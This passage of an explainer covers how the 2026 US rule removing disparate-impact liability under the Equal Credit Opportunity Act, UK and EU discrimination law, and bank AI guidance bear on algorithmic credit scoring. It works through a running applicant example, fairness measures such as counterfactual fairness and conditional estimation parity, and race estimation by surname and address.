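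The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for most of the regulation, reversed this position in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes the old language and states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. It follows a 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

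The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other protected grounds. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, but the credit law has no such phrase.

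Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also cite a 1976 Senate report in which the committee expected courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices, using *Griggs* as a guide.

The best precedent for allowing disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. That section also has no language about effects, but the Supreme Court decided in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*, that it allows such claims. The CFPB replies that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the housing law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no comparable exemption.

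The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows these claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law, so a court could reject the CFPB's interpretation.

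### Neutral criteria and deliberate proxies

The CFPB's new official commentary allows criteria that are neutral on their face, unless a lender designs or uses them as proxies to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. Income and debt are neutral, and Ana's lender uses them to predict repayment, so under the rule the 29 points she loses would not violate the Act.

Because disparate treatment requires intent, the law can treat two lenders with identical models differently. Suppose one lender deducts points for a postcode because its manager wants fewer borrowers of the race that lives there, while another deducts the same points because an algorithm selected the postcode from hundreds of features. Under this rule, only the manager's choice counts as disparate treatment, even if the postcode is a proxy for race in both models. An attribute flip would give the same result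 for both lenders, and so would a full counterfactual, because the results depend only on what a model does, not on why someone built it that way.

Many commenters told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that the Act still covers neutral policies that serve as proxies or pretexts for discrimination, but this does not help an applicant whose lender used a proxy unintentionally. The CFPB also said that disparate-impact liability might discourage developers from using AI to expand access to credit.

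An audit could still be useful as evidence. One industry commenter pointed out that parts of a disparate-impact case can help to prove disparate treatment. If an auditor showed a lender that a postcode added nothing to its predictions except information about race, and the lender kept using the postcode, a court might infer intent, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The CFPB declined to say whether statistical imbalances alone could prove disparate treatment and left that question to the courts.

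### Lawsuits and the laws that remain

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in the federal court for Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists the three changes they are challenging: the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Rouzer wrote it for the National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

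The National Fair Housing Alliance had already sued in the District of Columbia. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the Alliance is asking the court to vacate the rule, arguing among other things that it conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB did not respond adequately to comments. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

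Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims, including the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposes to repeal its regulations on these claims and leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Repeal would remove HUD's detailed test, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's decision that the Act allows these claims.

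For car loans, credit cards and other personal loans, applicants have to rely on state law. The NCLC lists statutes against credit discrimination in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair lending law. Ana could bring a federal claim over the effects of a mortgage lender's score, but whether she could bring a similar claim over a car loan might depend on the state where she lives.

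### What bank examiners look for

Bank supervisors can also raise concerns without waiting for an applicant to sue. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining their use of AI. The framework follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", so the title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) does not refer to machines that surpass humans.

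The OCC's supervisory framework covers credit decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners are to look more closely at uses with serious consequences and may consider how well a bank can explain its system and whether the data are representative. The framework sets no enforceable standards and does not change banks' legal duties, but it may still influence banks because they usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

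Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B still requires lenders to notify applicants of a refusal and give reasons. Ana's notice might accurately list her income and debt ratio as the reasons without revealing that she would have been approved had she belonged to the other group.

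In April 2026 the OCC also withdrew 1997 examination guidance specific to credit scores, including an appendix on compliance (*Bulletin 2026-13*, 2026).

### Would a fair score be disparate treatment?

A lender that adopted the counterfactually fair score to help Ana could break the law. That score lowers Tom's from 57 to 42.5, so the lender refuses him. If the lender changed only Tom's recorded group, his score would be 71.5 and he would get the loan, so under the but-for test, the lender refused him because of his group.

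For race or sex, the fair score would very likely be unlawful in the United States, whatever happens to the 2026 rule. The CFPB states that directly considering a protected attribute when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. The lender could reply that it uses group only to remove the influence of group, and that Tom would receive the same 42.5 if he had belonged to the other group. That is true under Definition 5, but a court would probably look at how the lender treated his actual application.

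Lenders have several ways to reduce the problem, each with its own drawback:

- A lender could build a Level 1 score, which needs no record of the applicant's group, but hardly any features qualify.
- It could use group in training but not in scoring, as in Di Stefano and colleagues' method. No applicant's score then depends on a recorded group. But a lender that chooses its criteria to help one group may still be at risk, because the new commentary covers proxies meant to advantage people as well as those meant to disadvantage them.
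- It could limit the method to age, which the Act allows a statistically sound scoring system to consider within limits.
- It could keep its ordinary score and use group only for audits. This avoids treating applicants differently, but it leaves the unfairness in the score until the lender finds a lawful way to change it.

The Act exempts certain special purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged people from its ban on discrimination. Before the 2026 rule, a bank could use one to offer Ana easier terms without lowering Tom's score. The rule stops for-profit lenders from selecting participants by race, colour, national origin or sex, but its new restrictions do not apply to nonprofit lenders. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August 2026 seven federal agencies also withdrew guidance from 2022 that had encouraged such programmes.

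In arguing against disparate-impact liability, the CFPB worries that lenders who fear such claims will adjust their policies by race to balance the results, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Opponents reply that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing this. A lender that used a counterfactually fair score would be an example, since such a score can equalise approval rates only by treating identical files differently.

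### Direct and indirect discrimination in the UK

UK law divides the subject in a similar way but puts the boundary in a different place. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, warn that a model built to comply with US law may break UK law. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, whatever the lender's motive. There is no general ban on knowing or considering the characteristic if doing so doesn't lead to worse treatment.

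Direct discrimination also covers an *exact proxy*, a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. For example, when men and women had different statutory retirement ages, the courts treated a rule based on retirement age as a rule based on sex. A lender that used such a criterion would be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. Income is not an exact proxy for Ana's group, since Ben earns the same, and neither is a postcode where people of several races live.

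These looser proxies come under indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The claimant does not have to prove why the group is at a disadvantage. Ana would need to show that the lender's criteria exclude a larger share of her group than of others, but not that employers underpaid her. She could therefore bring her claim without a causal graph.

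The lender can defend the criterion by proving that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Protecting repayment is such an aim, and Sargeant and Magnusson expect income, employment and debts to be legitimate features for pursuing it. A court would weigh the lender's need against the harm to the group and consider whether a less discriminatory method was available. A lender whose algorithm picked out a postcode would have to justify that choice in the UK, but not under the CFPB's rule.

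Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, even if the motive is good. The UK Supreme Court has held that a policy that directly favours one racial group discriminates against everyone outside it. A lender could therefore include race in a model without automatically breaking the law, but it would have no defence if the model refused Tom because of his race. The law treats age more leniently, and financial firms may use it to price risk.

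The Finnish tribunal in the Svea Ekonomi case considered whether the company could justify its scoring. It accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but wanted the company to look at the applicant's own income, debts, assets and employment instead of relying only on statistics about other people. It said age might be relevant for young applicants, but sex could not be, because EU law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.

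This reasoning broadly supports the approach of Ana's lender, which looks at each applicant's own finances. It might not support the counterfactually fair score, which marks Tom down because he earns less than the average for his group, even though he earns more than Ana and owes less. A tribunal that objected to judging one man by other men's payment records might also object to judging Tom by other men's incomes.

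### Legal causation and causal models

Lawyers and causal modellers both ask what would have happened "but for" something, though they mean different things by the phrase. Sargeant and Magnusson divide legal causation into two questions: whether the result would have occurred but for the act, and whether the act contributed enough to make the person legally responsible. In direct discrimination, the protected characteristic causes the less favourable treatment, whereas in indirect discrimination, the lender's criterion causes the disadvantage.

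A structural causal model such as Ana's also covers events before the lender was involved. It can show that she would have received the loan but for her group, although employers and earlier lenders account for all of that effect. The second legal question limits how far back a court will look. Courts also reach their findings from documents, testimony and statistics, without writing down equations. This makes their method more flexible but leaves them open to Kohler-Hausmann's objection that but-for reasoning misdescribes race.

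Sargeant and Magnusson propose a measure that they think fits the law better than existing fairness criteria. They start with the estimation error, ε, which is the model's predicted probability of an outcome minus the true probability. *Conditional estimation parity* requires the average error to be the same in every group among people with the same legitimate features:

E[ε | protected attribute, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]

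Under this measure, a lender may respond to true differences in risk but is responsible for its own mistakes. In Ana's case, if the ordinary score predicts repayment correctly, its error is zero for everyone, so it satisfies the measure even though it is counterfactually unfair.

The fair score, by contrast, fails because it understates risk for one group and overstates it for the other. On the same scale, Ana's fair score of 57.5 corresponds to a 7.9 percent chance of default, but her true chance is 12.4 percent. Tom's 42.5 corresponds to a 12.6 percent chance, but his true chance is 8.0 percent.

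No court has adopted conditional estimation parity, and a lender can't calculate it exactly because nobody observes true probabilities. It also depends on deciding which features are legitimate, the same judgement an analyst makes when choosing paths. But it reflects a difference in purpose between discrimination law, which mostly holds lenders responsible for the disadvantage they add, and counterfactual fairness, which also requires them not to pass on disadvantage that others have added.

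### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI and adds duties that apply before anyone complains of discrimination, such as managing risks, examining data for possible bias and arranging human oversight. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, has postponed these duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

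Until then, lenders in the EU remain subject to existing discrimination and data protection laws. The AI Act does not require counterfactual fairness or any other single measure, so a lender that examines its data for bias will still have to choose a comparison and defend it.

The amendments may make that examination easier because they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). UK law already lets organisations process data on personal characteristics if they need it to review whether groups receive equal treatment.

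### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Most US lenders outside the mortgage market lack the data for these comparisons, because they may not ask applicants about race or sex. The ban comes from Regulation B, which makes exceptions for certain tests that lenders run on themselves, and the 2026 rule left it unchanged. Lenders and regulators commonly estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, s, and on where the members of each group live, g:

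P(A = 1 | s, g) = P(A = 1 | s) P(g | A = 1) ÷ Σₐ P(A = a | s) P(g | A = a)

Suppose that 60 percent of people with Ana's surname belong to the disadvantaged group. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 1,000 members of that group and 3 in every 1,000 members of the other. The estimated probability that she belongs to the disadvantaged group is

(0.6 × 0.001) ÷ (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.003) = 1/3

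The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption can fail if, for example, members who changed their surname when they married into another group tend to live in different areas from the rest of their group.

An auditor can add up such probabilities over thousands of applicants to estimate each group's approval rate, though the errors described earlier can still distort the gap between them. The estimate is of little use for Ana alone, because it implies a one-third chance that she would score 72 in the other group and a two-thirds chance that she would score 14. If the lender used the estimate of 1/3 in the fair score instead of her actual group, she would get 38 instead of 57.5, and the lender would refuse her. The lender would also be using her surname and address as stand-ins for race, which could itself count as disparate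 treatment.

Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws for which lenders might need the estimates. The rule therefore neither approves nor forbids the practice. A mortgage lender still has a strong reason to examine its results by race, because it can face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A lender that makes only personal loans, in a state that doesn't allow such claims, has much less reason to do so.
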